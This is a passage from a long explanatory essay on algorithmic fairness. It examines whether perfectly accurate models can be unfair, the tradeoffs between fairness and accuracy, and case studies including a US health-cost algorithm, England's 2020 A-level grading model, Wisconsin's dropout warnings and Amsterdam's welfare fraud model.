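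The defenders' own arguments show the same limit. Diabetes screening fails two parity tests without wronging anyone, and the bank that scores by neighbourhood discriminates deliberately yet passes a calibration test. A test result alone therefore cannot establish discrimination or rule it out. Tests of this kind also cannot settle the separate question of whether a procedure makes an unjust inequality better or worse.

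Whether formal fairness actively preserves inequality remains an open question. Fazelpour and Lipton show that companies use fairness metrics as certificates. The hiring platform pymetrics advertised its system as "proven to be free of gender and ethnic bias" based on demographic parity alone. Legislators have also been tempted to rely on such metrics. Corbett-Davies and colleagues mention an unsuccessful 2019 Idaho bill that would have required equal error rates in pretrial risk tools. In these cases, people read too much into a statistical result. To show that inequality lasted longer as a consequence, researchers would have to compare institutions that relied on such certificates with similar ones that did not.

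## Can a perfectly accurate model be unfair?

A model that makes no mistakes satisfies both separation and sufficiency, even when base rates differ, so perfect prediction is one of the two exceptions to the impossibility result. Hardt and colleagues thought that nobody could reasonably call such a model discriminatory. On that view, unfairness is a kind of error, and better prediction will remove it. Critics argue that a model without errors can still perpetuate an existing inequality, so fairness must require something besides accuracy.

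### A model with no errors

In the earlier example of two groups of 1,000 people, 400 people in group a and 200 in group b will have the outcome. The imperfect model flagged 400 and 200 people and was right about half of them. A perfect model flags just as many people, but everyone it flags will have the outcome and nobody else will, so sufficiency holds. Separation holds too, because both error rates are zero in both groups. The model still flags 40% of group a and 20% of group b.

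Nearly perfect models behave similarly. *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality* (Kasy, 2024) proves that as a decision-maker's losses from mistakes approach zero, so do the differences between groups in error rates and precision. The gaps in error rates shrink because every group's error rate is itself approaching zero. The guarantee is weaker for small groups, because a model can be wrong about a large share of a small group without adding much to its total errors.

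Greater accuracy can also widen the disparity. Under separation, as shown earlier, the gap in flag rates equals the gap in base rates times TPR − FPR, where TPR (the true positive rate) is the share of people with the outcome whom the model flags. With a TPR of 0.8 and an FPR of 0.2, the model flags 44% of group a and 32% of group b, a gap of 12 points. With perfect accuracy, the gap is 20 points.

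Sufficiency has the reverse effect. Suppose a flagged person has a chance v of the outcome and an unflagged person a chance u, each the same in both groups. If the model flags a share q of a group, that group's base rate is q·v + (1 − q)·u. Subtracting one group's base rate from the other's gives:

gap in flags = gap in base rates ÷ (v − u)

Since v − u cannot exceed 1, the gap in flags can never be smaller than the gap in base rates.

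| Model | Flags in group a | Flags in group b | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery that flags 30% of everyone (separation) | 30% | 30% | 0 points |
| TPR 0.8, FPR 0.2 (separation) | 44% | 32% | 12 points |
| Perfect prediction (both criteria) | 40% | 20% | 20 points |
| v = 0.6, u = 0.1 (sufficiency) | 60% | 20% | 40 points |

Greater accuracy therefore widens the disparity under separation and narrows it under sufficiency. COMPAS, which came closer to sufficiency, gave higher-risk ratings to 59% of Black defendants and 35% of white defendants, a gap of 24 points, while their rearrest rates differed by 12 points. A perfect predictor of rearrest would have halved the gap in ratings. Even where greater accuracy widens the gap, it can help both groups. Moving from the second row of the table to the third spares 4 in 100 people in group a and 12 in 100 in group b.

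### From an accurate prediction to an unfair decision

An unequal flag rate does not by itself show that anyone has been wronged. A perfect test for diabetes would flag a larger share of Asian Americans than of white Americans, and the people it flagged would get treatment. To show that a perfect model is unfair, a critic also needs a premise about what the label measures, how the difference between the groups arose, or what the institution does to the people it flags.

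The label may mismeasure what matters. Cooper and Abrams (2021), in *Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research*, point out that accuracy usually means agreement with recorded labels. For example, American lenders denied loans to qualified Black applicants and marked them as likely defaulters. A model that reproduced those records exactly would score 100% and be wrong about every one of those applicants. Defenders of accuracy can fully accept this criticism and ask for a better label, because the model does not predict repayment accurately.

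A better label does not help when the label is already correct but the outcome it records results from injustice. Kasy imagines a company that promotes the employees whom an algorithm expects to contribute most to profits. The company passes over two Black employees because the algorithm predicts that one is more likely to have children and the other to have elderly relatives to care for, which might limit their work outside regular hours. An economist testifies that the system is not discriminatory, since it maximises profit as intended. Suppose the predictions are correct, and the two employees do more caregiving because their families have had less money to pay for care. More data would only confirm the predictions. Whether the company wrongs the employees by acting on them is a moral question, and philosophers disagree about it.

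The harm may also come from the action taken in response to a prediction. A court that correctly predicts that a defendant will miss a hearing can jail the defendant or arrange transport to the courthouse. The prediction and its error rates are the same in both cases. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, argues that a model's statistical properties tend to have "at best a nebulous relationship" with what happens to people.

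Pretrial detention may involve all of these problems at once, and each calls for a different remedy. Measuring offending more accurately would not undo the injustice that Green says causes differences in risk, and jail would still do harm even if both the measurement and the injustice were addressed. A county could reduce that harm by replacing detention with support, without changing its predictions.

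### Bias-preserving and bias-transforming metrics

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, in *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning*, made the perfect predictor into a test for fairness metrics. They call a metric *bias-preserving* if a classifier that reproduces its target labels without error always satisfies it, and *bias-transforming* if such a classifier can fail it. Applying the test takes one substitution: replace the model's output Ŷ with the label Y and see whether the formula is bound to be true. For false positive rates, the formula then contains P(Y = 1 | Y = 0, A = a), which is zero in every group, so the rates are always equal. For demographic parity, it becomes

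P(Y = 1 | A = a) = P(Y = 1 | A = b)

which states that the base rates are equal. In the two-group example they are not, so demographic parity is bias-transforming.

Wachter and colleagues applied the test to 20 metrics from a 2018 survey by Sahil Verma and Julia Rubin and counted 13 as bias-preserving. Eleven pass outright, including separation, predictive parity and calibration. The other two require that the protected attribute not directly affect the output, so a perfect classifier satisfies them only if it can predict perfectly without using that attribute. Several formulas in the paper's appendix mistakenly swap Y and Ŷ, but this does not affect the count because the two are equal for a perfect classifier.

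The test shows why the impossibility result can make the choice between criteria seem more important than it is. Separation and sufficiency conflict over how to distribute a model's mistakes, but a model that makes no mistakes satisfies both. Wachter and colleagues therefore regard the choice among bias-preserving metrics as an engineering decision about errors. That choice leaves open whether the labels are an acceptable standard. In hiring, for instance, the label might record whom managers hired in the past or who passed probation, and a hostile workplace can cause people to fail probation.

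"Bias-preserving" is a slightly misleading name for separation, because separation allows a model to reproduce the disparity in the labels but does not require it. The lottery in the table also satisfies separation, since it flags 30% of the people with the outcome and 30% of those without it, and it removes the disparity completely. The disparity returns when developers also pursue accuracy. Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that classifiers that give everyone the same answer satisfy many fairness definitions. They reasonably defend testing the perfect classifier on the grounds that developers look for the most accurate model that meets a definition.

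Calibration is a stricter constraint because it requires a group's average score to equal its base rate, which is 0.4 in group a and 0.2 in group b, however well the score predicts. Even a useless score that gives every person their group's base rate meets this constraint. The number of people an institution flags depends on its threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, it would flag nobody in either group using that score.

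Wachter and colleagues also use "bias" more broadly than people do in ordinary speech. They define it as any systematic preference for making positive decisions about one group, whatever the reason, so their test cannot separate a difference caused by injustice from a harmless one. They also do not recommend every metric that fails the test. A bank that enforced demographic parity blindly might lend to people who could not repay, bankrupt some of them and deepen the inequality it meant to reduce. The main practical advantage of demographic parity is that anyone with a record of the decisions can check it. Checking separation requires knowing whether rejected applicants would have repaid, and banks rarely lend to them just to find out. The legal consequences Wachter and colleagues draw from the test depend on European equality law.

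### Merit, inequality and power

Kasy and Abebe (2020), in *Fairness, Equality, and Power in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, use the perfect predictor to ask whose interests a fairness criterion serves. In their model, an employer hires people to maximise the total of M − c, where c is the cost of hiring someone and M is the person's "merit", meaning whatever the decision-maker wants, such as productivity. Suppose a worker either has merit or does not, and the employer can tell which. The employer then hires all the workers who have merit and no one else, in every group. Its decisions therefore satisfy predictive parity, and it counts as fair because it has pursued its own objective without error.

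The model has a separate variable, Y, for what matters to the people affected, such as income or time in jail. Fairness can improve while the distribution of Y becomes more unequal. In one of Kasy and Abebe's examples, half the applicants are advantaged and half are disadvantaged, and half of each group is productive. Advantaged applicants start with one unit of income, disadvantaged applicants start with none, and a job adds one unit. A subsidy leads the employer to hire every disadvantaged applicant and every productive advantaged applicant. Three quarters of the applicants end up with one unit and a quarter with two.

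When the government abolishes the subsidy, the employer hires only productive people, and predictive parity, which the subsidy had violated, now holds. But a quarter of the applicants now have no income, half have one unit and a quarter have two, which raises the variance of income from 3/16 to 1/2. The example shows that a policy change can satisfy a fairness criterion while making incomes less equal. It does not show that the subsidy is good policy, because it leaves out who pays for it.

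Kasy and Abebe also applied their approach to the COMPAS data. They estimated how risk scores affect time in jail and compared three sets of scores. The first lowered Black defendants' scores by a point and raised white defendants' by a point. The second kept the actual scores. The third gave a 10 to everyone who was rearrested and a 1 to everyone else, as a perfect predictor would. The interquartile range in the table is the spread of the middle half of all defendants.

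| Scores | Mean days in jail, Black defendants | Mean days in jail, white defendants | Gap in days | Interquartile range in days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusted by race | 49.1 | 36.9 | 12.2 | 23.8 |
| Actual | 53.0 | 29.5 | 23.5 | 25.0 |
| Perfect prediction | 65.9 | 42.9 | 23.0 | 59.9 |

Kasy and Abebe conclude that inequality grows both between and within racial groups as predictive parity improves. The figures only partly support this. Removing the racial adjustment roughly doubles the gap between Black and white defendants, but perfect prediction then leaves the gap almost unchanged. Perfect prediction does widen the overall spread, though some of that increase probably reflects the decision to give everyone one of the two most extreme scores. The estimates also assume that the scores are as good as random among defendants with the same race, sex, age, criminal record and charge, which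 Kasy and Abebe call a strong assumption.

They propose two other criteria. The first is an algorithm's causal effect on inequality. An auditor chooses an outcome that matters to people, a measure of inequality and a population, which can be a whole country rather than just the applicants. The auditor then estimates how a favourable decision changes that outcome for people with different features, and uses those estimates to calculate how a new algorithm would change inequality across the population.

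The second yardstick is power, meaning who gets to choose the objective. Kasy and Abebe measure it by working out how much weight an institution would have to give each person's welfare for its decisions to make sense. Suppose helping anyone costs one unit and is worthwhile when the person's benefit multiplied by their weight exceeds that cost. Helping someone who gains half a unit then implies a weight above 2, and passing over someone who would gain two units implies a weight below one half. The weights describe the pattern of decisions, not anybody's motives.

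Kasy has since made the criticism more sharply, arguing that most definitions of fairness encode the decision-maker's interests, such as profit, rather than those of disadvantaged groups. This criticism applies better to a private employer than to a court, whose stated objective is to protect the public, including people in disadvantaged neighbourhoods. The proposed measures also depend on contestable choices. For example, variance counts every difference in income as inequality, whether or not it is unjust.

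### Does fairness cost accuracy?

If a perfect model can be unfair, making it fair may require making it wrong about some people. The number of errors depends on the fairness criterion. The perfect model in the two-group example already satisfies separation, so meeting that criterion requires no errors. Demographic parity requires the model to flag both groups at the same rate. If that rate is 30%, the model must miss 100 people in group a and wrongly flag 100 in group b. No other shared rate produces fewer than 200 mistakes among the 2,000 people, so a model that satisfies demographic parity can be right at most 90% of the time.

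Existing models are seldom perfectly accurate, and researchers have often improved accuracy and fairness together by collecting more data or correcting for bias in the data they had. But researchers often present the problem as maximising accuracy subject to a fairness constraint. *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (2026), a study of property tax assessments, explains that such a constraint must reduce accuracy when the most accurate model makes different errors across groups and nobody can improve it for the group it serves worst. Equality then requires making the model worse for everyone else. Cooper and Abrams argue that the phrase "cost of fairness" puts the burden of justification on fairness, when one could equally speak of the "cost of accuracy".

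*No-Free-Fairness* (2026) argues that fairness can conflict with learning efficiently from limited data, even where a perfectly fair and accurate model exists. Developers may therefore be unable to find that model.

A more hopeful line of work relies on *model multiplicity*, the fact that many models can be equally accurate while making different mistakes. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) explains that one of two equally accurate models may select far more people from one group while the other selects from both at similar rates. The imperfect model in the two-group example missed 200 people in group a and wrongly flagged another 200. A model that missed 300 and wrongly flagged 100 would make the same number of mistakes but flag only 20% of group a, the same share as in group b. Whether anyone could build that model depends on the data. The two models would also not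 be equally good for every purpose, since a missed case and a wrong flag rarely do the same harm.

*Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) reports experiments on how much disparate impact and accuracy vary among models trained on the same data. The highest and lowest disparate impact often differed by about 20%, while accuracy varied by less than 5% in almost all cases. The main exception was a random forest model trained on American mortgage data, where choosing the least disparate version could reduce accuracy by about 5%. The experiments used public datasets that are smaller than those companies hold, so commercial results may differ.

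These findings matter for whether companies should have to look for less discriminatory models. *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (2025) points out that the case for such a duty depends on how much disparity a search can remove, which researchers know little about in general. *Allocation Multiplicity* (2025) cautions that the promised benefits may not appear in practice. Multiplicity also does not answer the perfect-predictor argument, because only one set of decisions agrees with every label, and the room to choose a different set disappears as accuracy approaches 100%.

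Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, argue that the accuracy a model loses when it is made fairer is not necessarily a real loss. They trained models on the COMPAS data and adjusted them towards demographic parity. Compared with the most accurate model, the model closest to parity lost 30.93% in measured accuracy for Black people and 4.51% for everyone else. But they point out that the models predict the risk of rearrest, while courts want to know about offending. They cite, among other evidence, a finding that Black people make up an estimated 12.5% of illegal drug users in the United States but 29% of drug arrests. They also appeal to model multiplicity, the idea that different models can be equally accurate, though they do not test whether an equally accurate alternative exists.

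They describe a similar result from Khern-am-nuai and Leying Zou's earlier study of mortgage applications, which used the lender's past decision as the label. A fairness constraint reduced the gap in approval rates between Black applicants and others from 17.4% to 1.5%. Accuracy fell by about 3 percentage points overall and by almost 15 for Black applicants. But a "mistake" could mean approving someone whom a lender had wrongly refused, or someone who would have defaulted, and we can't tell which from past decisions.

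Cofone and Khern-am-nuai make a good case that measured accuracy can overstate how much accuracy is lost by making a model fair, but they do not show that the true loss in criminal justice is zero. Flagging both groups at the same rate exactly corrects the bias in arrest data only if the same share of each group belongs above the threshold. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai know of no evidence that Black people commit crimes at a significantly higher rate. But if Green is right that a real difference would remain without biased policing, some of the lost accuracy is real. A court then has to decide whether to accept that loss or respond to high risk with something other than detention. Arrest records cannot settle the disagreement because they leave out every offence that did not lead to an arrest.

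## What happened when predictive models were used in unequal conditions?

The argument so far has relied mostly on algebra, invented examples and the COMPAS data. Researchers and journalists have examined models used in American health care, English exams, Wisconsin schools and Amsterdam's welfare office, and economists have simulated what newer models would do in the American mortgage market. None of these studies measured whether a model changed the overall inequality between groups, so each tests only part of the argument.

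### Predicting medical cost in place of illness

American hospitals and insurers run care management programmes, which give patients with complex illnesses extra attention from nurses and doctors. Places are expensive, so many organisations use commercial software to decide who should have them. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, October 2019) examined one widely used product using data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically put forward patients with scores in the top 3%. For everyone else above the 55th percentile, it asked the patient's doctor to consider enrolment.

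The software was trained to predict a patient's total medical cost in the following year, and race was not among its inputs. It came close to satisfying sufficiency for cost. At the median score, the following year's medical costs were $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. But Black patients were in worse health than white patients with the same score. At the cut-off for automatic selection, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for white patients.

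The two results fit together because Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for the gap, including transport, competing demands from work and childcare, distrust of the health system and how doctors perceive Black patients. Whatever the reasons, they write, "accurate prediction of costs necessarily means being racially biased on health."

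Their best-known figure comes from a simulation that swapped healthier white patients above the cut-off for sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation uses illnesses from the year being predicted, which no model could know in advance. It also moves only Black patients above the cut-off, so sick white patients below it stay there. The figure is therefore a better measure of how large the gap was than of what a hospital could achieve.

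For a more realistic comparison, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three models on the hospital's data, changing only the label. The table describes the 3% of patients each model scored highest.

| Target label | Black share of those selected | Share of all costs they account for | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
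| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the Black share of the highest-risk group. It also made the model worse at finding expensive patients and better at finding sick ones, so whether the fairer model was less accurate depends on which outcome the hospital wants to predict. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the problem. When the model was trained to predict a combination of cost and health, the excess of chronic conditions among Black patients, compared with white patients with the same scores, fell by 84%.

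This is strong evidence that a model can pass a formal test against a bad label and still send help to the wrong people. It is weaker evidence against accuracy as a standard, because the remedy was to predict the right outcome. Showing that a model can be unfair even when its label is correct is harder and needs a different case. Black patients in the sample averaged 1.9 active chronic illnesses and white patients 1.2. Predicting illness accurately does not explain or remove that difference, but it directs more help to the sicker group, whereas predicting rearrest accurately directs more detention to the group with more arrests.

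### Better predictions of mortgage default

Mortgage default is a less troublesome label than medical cost, since a lender does want to know who will repay. In *Predictably Unequal?*, Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2022) studied who would benefit if lenders predicted default with better statistical methods. Using about 10 million American mortgages made between 2009 and 2013, they compared the predictions of logistic regression, a traditional model, with those of machine-learning models such as a random forest, which combines many decision trees.

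The newer model predicts a lower risk of default than the traditional one for about 65% of white and Asian borrowers, compared with about 50% of Black and Hispanic borrowers. Fuster and colleagues conclude that machine learning would offer lower interest rates to groups that already pay less. They also find that disadvantaged groups would benefit, because some people who could not get a mortgage under the traditional model would get one under the newer model.

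The unequal gains have two possible explanations. A more powerful model might infer borrowers' race from other information and use it to predict default, which the economists call triangulation. Or it might be more flexible and represent more complicated relationships between the permitted information and default. Fuster and colleagues find that flexibility accounts for most of the effect.

A more flexible model can disadvantage Black borrowers without inferring anyone's race. Suppose, for illustration, that a simple model gives everyone with a certain income a 6% risk of default. A flexible model finds that the risk is 4% for the two thirds with small loans and 10% for the third with large ones. If Black borrowers at that income are more likely to need large loans, perhaps because they have less family money for a deposit, the flexible model will raise the predicted risk for a larger share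 of them than of other borrowers, based on a real difference between small and large loans.

A regulator that stopped models from inferring race would leave most of the difference in place, because that difference comes from real relationships between default and people's finances. This supports the critics' claim that better prediction can favour people who are already better off. But Fuster and colleagues simulated a hypothetical lender, and their records cover only approved loans, so nobody knows whether rejected applicants would have repaid.

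Better prediction can also reduce disparities. *How Costly is Noise?* (2021) estimates that making credit scores equally precise for all groups could cut disparities in approval rates by about half for disadvantaged groups. This fits the hope of Hardt and colleagues that lenders would collect better data on minorities. It is also compatible with the earlier finding, which concerned a better method applied to everyone's existing records rather than better information about the people whose scores are least precise.

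### Grading students by their school's history

English students need A-level grades to get into university. In March 2020, the government cancelled that summer's exams because of the coronavirus. Ofqual, the exams regulator, had to find another way to award grades. According to Ofqual's *Executive summary* (2020), the aim was to give each student the grade they would most likely have achieved in the exam.

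Teachers proposed a grade for each student and ranked the students in each subject. The exam boards then ran a model that kept the ranking but adjusted the grades so that a school's results in a subject broadly matched its results in earlier years, with an allowance for the new students' previous attainment. Schools Week's *Exams 2020 no evidence poorer pupils disadvantaged concludes Ofqual* (2020) reports that about 40% of the A-level grades were lower than the teachers had proposed. After a public outcry, the government stopped relying on the calculated grades alone. Students received the higher of the teacher's grade and the calculated one, according to Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020).

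Some of the failures were prediction errors. Suppose nobody at a school has got higher than a B in physics for several years, but this year's best student is working at the level of an A*, the top grade. The model has few or no top grades to allocate to that school, so it lowers her grade because of earlier students' results. She would have got an A* in the exam, so the model's prediction is wrong. Small classes caused another error. There were too few past results to work from, so the exam boards relied more on teachers' grades, which tended to be more generous. A student could therefore get a better grade just by taking a subject that few others at the school had chosen.

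Even if the model had made none of these errors and had given every student exactly the grade they would have got in the exam, students who had spent years in worse schools would still have got lower grades, as they do in any normal year. The perfect-predictor argument therefore applies to the exams as much as to the model that imitated them. Holding the exams would address an objection to the model's mistakes, but not an objection to unequal schooling.

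It is harder to say whether the model also made class inequality worse, because the answer depends on which grades are counted. Schools Week reports that on results day, Ofqual's figures showed a bigger fall in grades of C or above for poorer students than for others. Ofqual then pointed out that the share of students with an A or A* had fallen less among poorer students. Ofqual's *Annex Q* (2020) describes the adjustments as similar in size across social groups, with larger cuts for better-off students at the top grades and for poorer students lower down.

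Ofqual later found no evidence that poorer pupils had been disadvantaged, though it was judging a model it was responsible for. All of these figures also compare the model's grades with teachers' grades. If teachers had been more generous to one group, a larger cut to that group's grades could have been a correction, but there are no exam results to check this against.

### Accurate warnings about school dropouts

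According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), Wisconsin's education department ran a Dropout Early Warning System for the state's public schools from 2012 to 2023. The system used more than 40 facts about each child in the middle grades, including test scores, family income and race, to predict whether the child would finish high school on time. Schools could look up the predictions, which, unlike COMPAS scores, were meant to get high-risk students help first.

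*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) compared the eighth-grade scores of about 215,000 students with their later outcomes. The prediction system sorted students well. About 97% of those it labelled low-risk graduated on time, compared with 83% of the moderate-risk group and fewer than 70% of the high-risk group.

Perdomo and colleagues used a *regression discontinuity* to test whether the labels helped students. The department labelled a student high-risk when the score fell below a fixed cut-off. Students just below and just above the cut-off were almost identical apart from the label, so a jump in graduation rates there would suggest that the label had made a difference. They estimated that labelling a student high-risk rather than moderate-risk raised the chance of graduating by 4.8 percentage points (95% confidence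 interval: −2.0 to 11.6).

This leaves open whether the warnings did nothing or did a fair amount of good. A gain of 5 points would be worth having, since it is about the difference between schools at the 35th and 85th percentiles for graduation. The estimate also covers only students near the cut-off, not those at greatest risk. But after nearly ten years of accurate predictions, nobody could show that more students had graduated. Perdomo and colleagues also cite a US Department of Education trial that randomly assigned about half of 73 schools in three Midwestern states to adopt a warning system. After a year, those schools had slightly less chronic absence but no improvement in suspensions or low grades.

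The scores also contained a racial disparity. They underestimated nearly every student's chance of graduating, but more so for white students. Among students whose real chance of graduating was 80%, white students had scores of about 0.35 and non-white students about 0.6. A school that helped the lowest-scoring students first would therefore reach the white students first, although both groups needed help equally. Perdomo and colleagues do not know whether this widened the gap in graduation rates. The disparity is a failure of sufficiency, which a formal test can detect and developers can correct, so the case also shows why such tests are worth running.

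Perdomo and colleagues then asked whether the state needed predictions about individuals. They trained one model on all the data and another only on facts about schools and districts, such as size, spending and average income. They tested both on about 40,000 students and looked at the 11% with the lowest scores from each model, the same share the state labelled high-risk. In the full model's group, 61% of students graduated on time, compared with 68% in the group chosen using only school and district facts.

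They argue that this difference hardly matters for deciding whom to help. Each list contains about 4,400 students, so if help raises every student's chance of graduating by 5 points, it produces about 220 extra graduates from either list. The conclusion depends on that assumption. If help instead led one in eight of the students who would not otherwise graduate to do so, the full model's list would yield about 215 extra graduates and the school-based list about 176. The school-based list also leaves out struggling students in successful schools.

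School-level facts predict so well because Wisconsin is heavily segregated. Five of its more than 500 high schools account for a tenth of the state's dropouts. More than two thirds of the students at those five schools are Black or Hispanic, and over 90% qualify for free or reduced-price lunches. This pattern fits a structural explanation of dropout, but it does not prove that the schools are the cause, since poverty affects both where children go to school and how they do there. Perdomo and colleagues warn against assuming the same would hold in a place like New York City. Perdomo told The Markup (2023) that predictions about whole schools would be much easier to act on. One reason is that a state can provide smaller classes or better buildings for a school, but not for individual students.

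### A fairness adjustment in Amsterdam

Amsterdam tried to do what much of the fairness literature recommends. Its caseworkers check each application for welfare benefits and send suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements or visit the applicant's home. In 2019, the city began designing Smart Check, a model to take over the first check. Officials wanted fewer investigations, a larger share of them justified, and no bias against vulnerable groups. They had good reason to be careful. The Dutch government resigned in 2021 over a scandal in which authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefits fraud.

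The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw obtained Amsterdam's welfare fraud model and its test results. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes the technical findings, and Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) covers the wider story. The model used 15 facts about an applicant, such as assets and earlier benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age. The city trained it on 3,400 past investigations, labelled by whether the application deserved investigation, which the city admitted was partly a matter of opinion.

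The first version produced these results for applicants with and without Dutch citizenship.

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrong flags as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrong flags as a share of applicants who did not need investigating (false positive rate) | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrong flags as a share of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |

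Non-Dutch applicants did worse on the first three measures, and Dutch applicants did worse on the last. The city chose the second measure to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly, a standard that differs slightly from separation. The table implies that about 40% of non-Dutch applicants and 53% of Dutch applicants did not need investigating. If the city had cut wrong flags to 13.7% of each group, a non-Dutch applicant who did not need investigating would still have faced a 34% chance of being flagged, compared with 26% for a Dutch one.

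To correct the model, the city reweighted its training data. It gave less weight to applications in which non-Western applicants had made a serious error and more weight to those in which Western applicants had, and did the reverse for applications without such errors. In tests on past applications, this removed most of the difference between the groups. It also increased the difference in false positive rates between full-time parents and other applicants, which the city had not checked.

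The city then tried the model on nearly 1,600 live applications in 2023. The bias returned in the opposite direction. Dutch applicants were now more likely than non-Dutch applicants to be wrongly flagged, and women were 22% more likely than men. The model also increased the number of investigations, and it was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation.

Lighthouse Reports has a plausible explanation for the extra investigations. More than half of the training cases deserved investigation, but caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people, so the cut-off was probably too low. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain, and some of it may be chance. For illustration, if the model had wrongly flagged 10% of 800 men and 12.2% of 800 women, a difference that large would arise by chance about one time in six.

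In November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. He later said he would have found it very hard to justify a biased algorithm. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" say that the model was not discriminating. Some of the team wanted another year to improve it. The city estimated it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on consultants.

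Amsterdam's Smart Check is good evidence that a model can pass a fairness test on old data and fail the same test in use. It is less useful as evidence for Green's argument, which concerns systems that satisfy a formal criterion and still deepen inequality, because Smart Check did not meet its criterion in use. The reporters also overstate slightly when they say that reducing bias on one measure is mathematically guaranteed to increase it on another. The impossibility result rules out equality on all the measures at once, but a better model can still narrow several gaps together.

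### Models compared with human decision-makers

When Amsterdam stopped the pilot, it went back to its caseworkers, who were also biased. The city had tested them while developing the model and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. The reweighted model was fairer than the caseworkers in tests before the pilot, but the live pilot did not show which was better. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model completely replaced the caseworkers' check, so the city could not compare the two, but the Pulitzer Center article describes a human reviewing the same applications.

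Nobody had measured the caseworkers' bias until there was a model to compare them with, which supports the claim by Kleinberg and colleagues that algorithms can make discrimination easier to find. Finding the bias did not lead to a remedy, and the city has several times postponed the report it promised on human bias in the welfare process.

Under a formal measure, bias against Dutch nationals is also the same kind of failure as bias against migrants. For substantive equality, the direction of the bias matters because extra investigations of migrants add to an existing disadvantage. Extra investigations of Dutch nationals may not, although the people affected are still welfare applicants with little money.

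The health care study gives the clearest example of a model that could reduce a disparity left by human decisions. Doctors made the final decision on most enrolments, and 19.2% of the patients who joined the programme were Black. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that choosing at random among patients with the same scores would have produced a Black share of 18.3%, so the doctors' judgement made little or no difference to the racial balance. Choosing the same number of patients by predicted illness would have raised the Black share to 29.2%. Those patients would have had 7.6% of all active chronic conditions in the sample, compared with 3.3% for the patients who enrolled.

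This was a simulation. The doctors had seen the cost-based scores, and enrolment also depended on practical matters such as where a patient received care, so the result does not compare a model with doctors working alone. The advantage also came from the label, since choosing patients by predicted cost would have given a Black share of 17.2%, lower than the doctors achieved.

Even a better model will change little if the people who receive its predictions ignore them. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* cites Cowgill and Stevenson (2020), who warn that building social preferences into a prediction can backfire when the final decision-maker does not share them. If a hospital adjusted its scores to favour disadvantaged patients, for example, doctors might stop trusting the scores. In Wisconsin, schools were free to ignore the warnings, and about a third of districts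 did not regularly log in to read them.

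## When is it wrong to act on accurate evidence of disadvantage?

Kasy's imaginary company passed over two Black employees because it predicted, perhaps correctly, that caring for relatives would limit their work. If the prediction was true, it is not obvious what the company did wrong by acting on it. Some philosophers and legal scholars find the fault in the prediction, others in the decision or in the evidence behind it.

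*Evidence Without Injustice* (Loi, Di Bello and Cangiotti, 2025) compares two policing systems that help to test these answers. The first uses records of past crime to forecast where crime will occur, and the police send extra patrols there. The second uses cameras spread evenly across the city. When someone reports a violent crime, the system scans nearby footage for suspects and directs officers to the scene or the streets around it.

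Both systems send police mainly to the same neighbourhoods. Loi and colleagues cite an estimate that violent crime in the United States is on average five times as common in Black neighbourhoods as in white ones. They attribute the difference to segregation, disinvestment and redlining, the practice of refusing mortgages in Black districts. Under either system, innocent residents of these neighbourhoods face a higher risk of being stopped, searched or shot by police.

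Even so, the forecasting system seems more unfair to Loi and colleagues than the cameras do, leaving aside privacy and consent, where the cameras may well be worse. This comparison rests on an intuition, and a reader who doesn't share it can conclude that the two systems are equally fair or equally unfair. Anyone who accepts the intuition needs a theory that explains the difference.

### Is the prediction itself unfair?

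The usual statistical criteria do not explain why the forecasts seem worse than the other system, because both systems produce more false alarms in minority neighbourhoods. Loi and colleagues think the forecasts would still seem worse even if the police demanded enough extra evidence before acting on them to make the two systems' false positive rates equal.

Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that most of these criteria are not requirements of fairness. He imagines 40 people, each randomly assigned a coin and one of two rooms. Each coin is labeled with its true chance of landing heads. An algorithm reports the labeled chance as the person's score and predicts heads if the score is above one half. Nobody could predict better, and the algorithm ignores the rooms. If the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels imply, the results are as follows.

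| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 with a 75% chance of heads, 8 with a 12.5% chance | 10 with a 60% chance, 10 with a 40% chance |
| Coins that land heads (base rate) | 50% | 50% |
| Predictions of heads | 60% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Precision | 75% | 60% |

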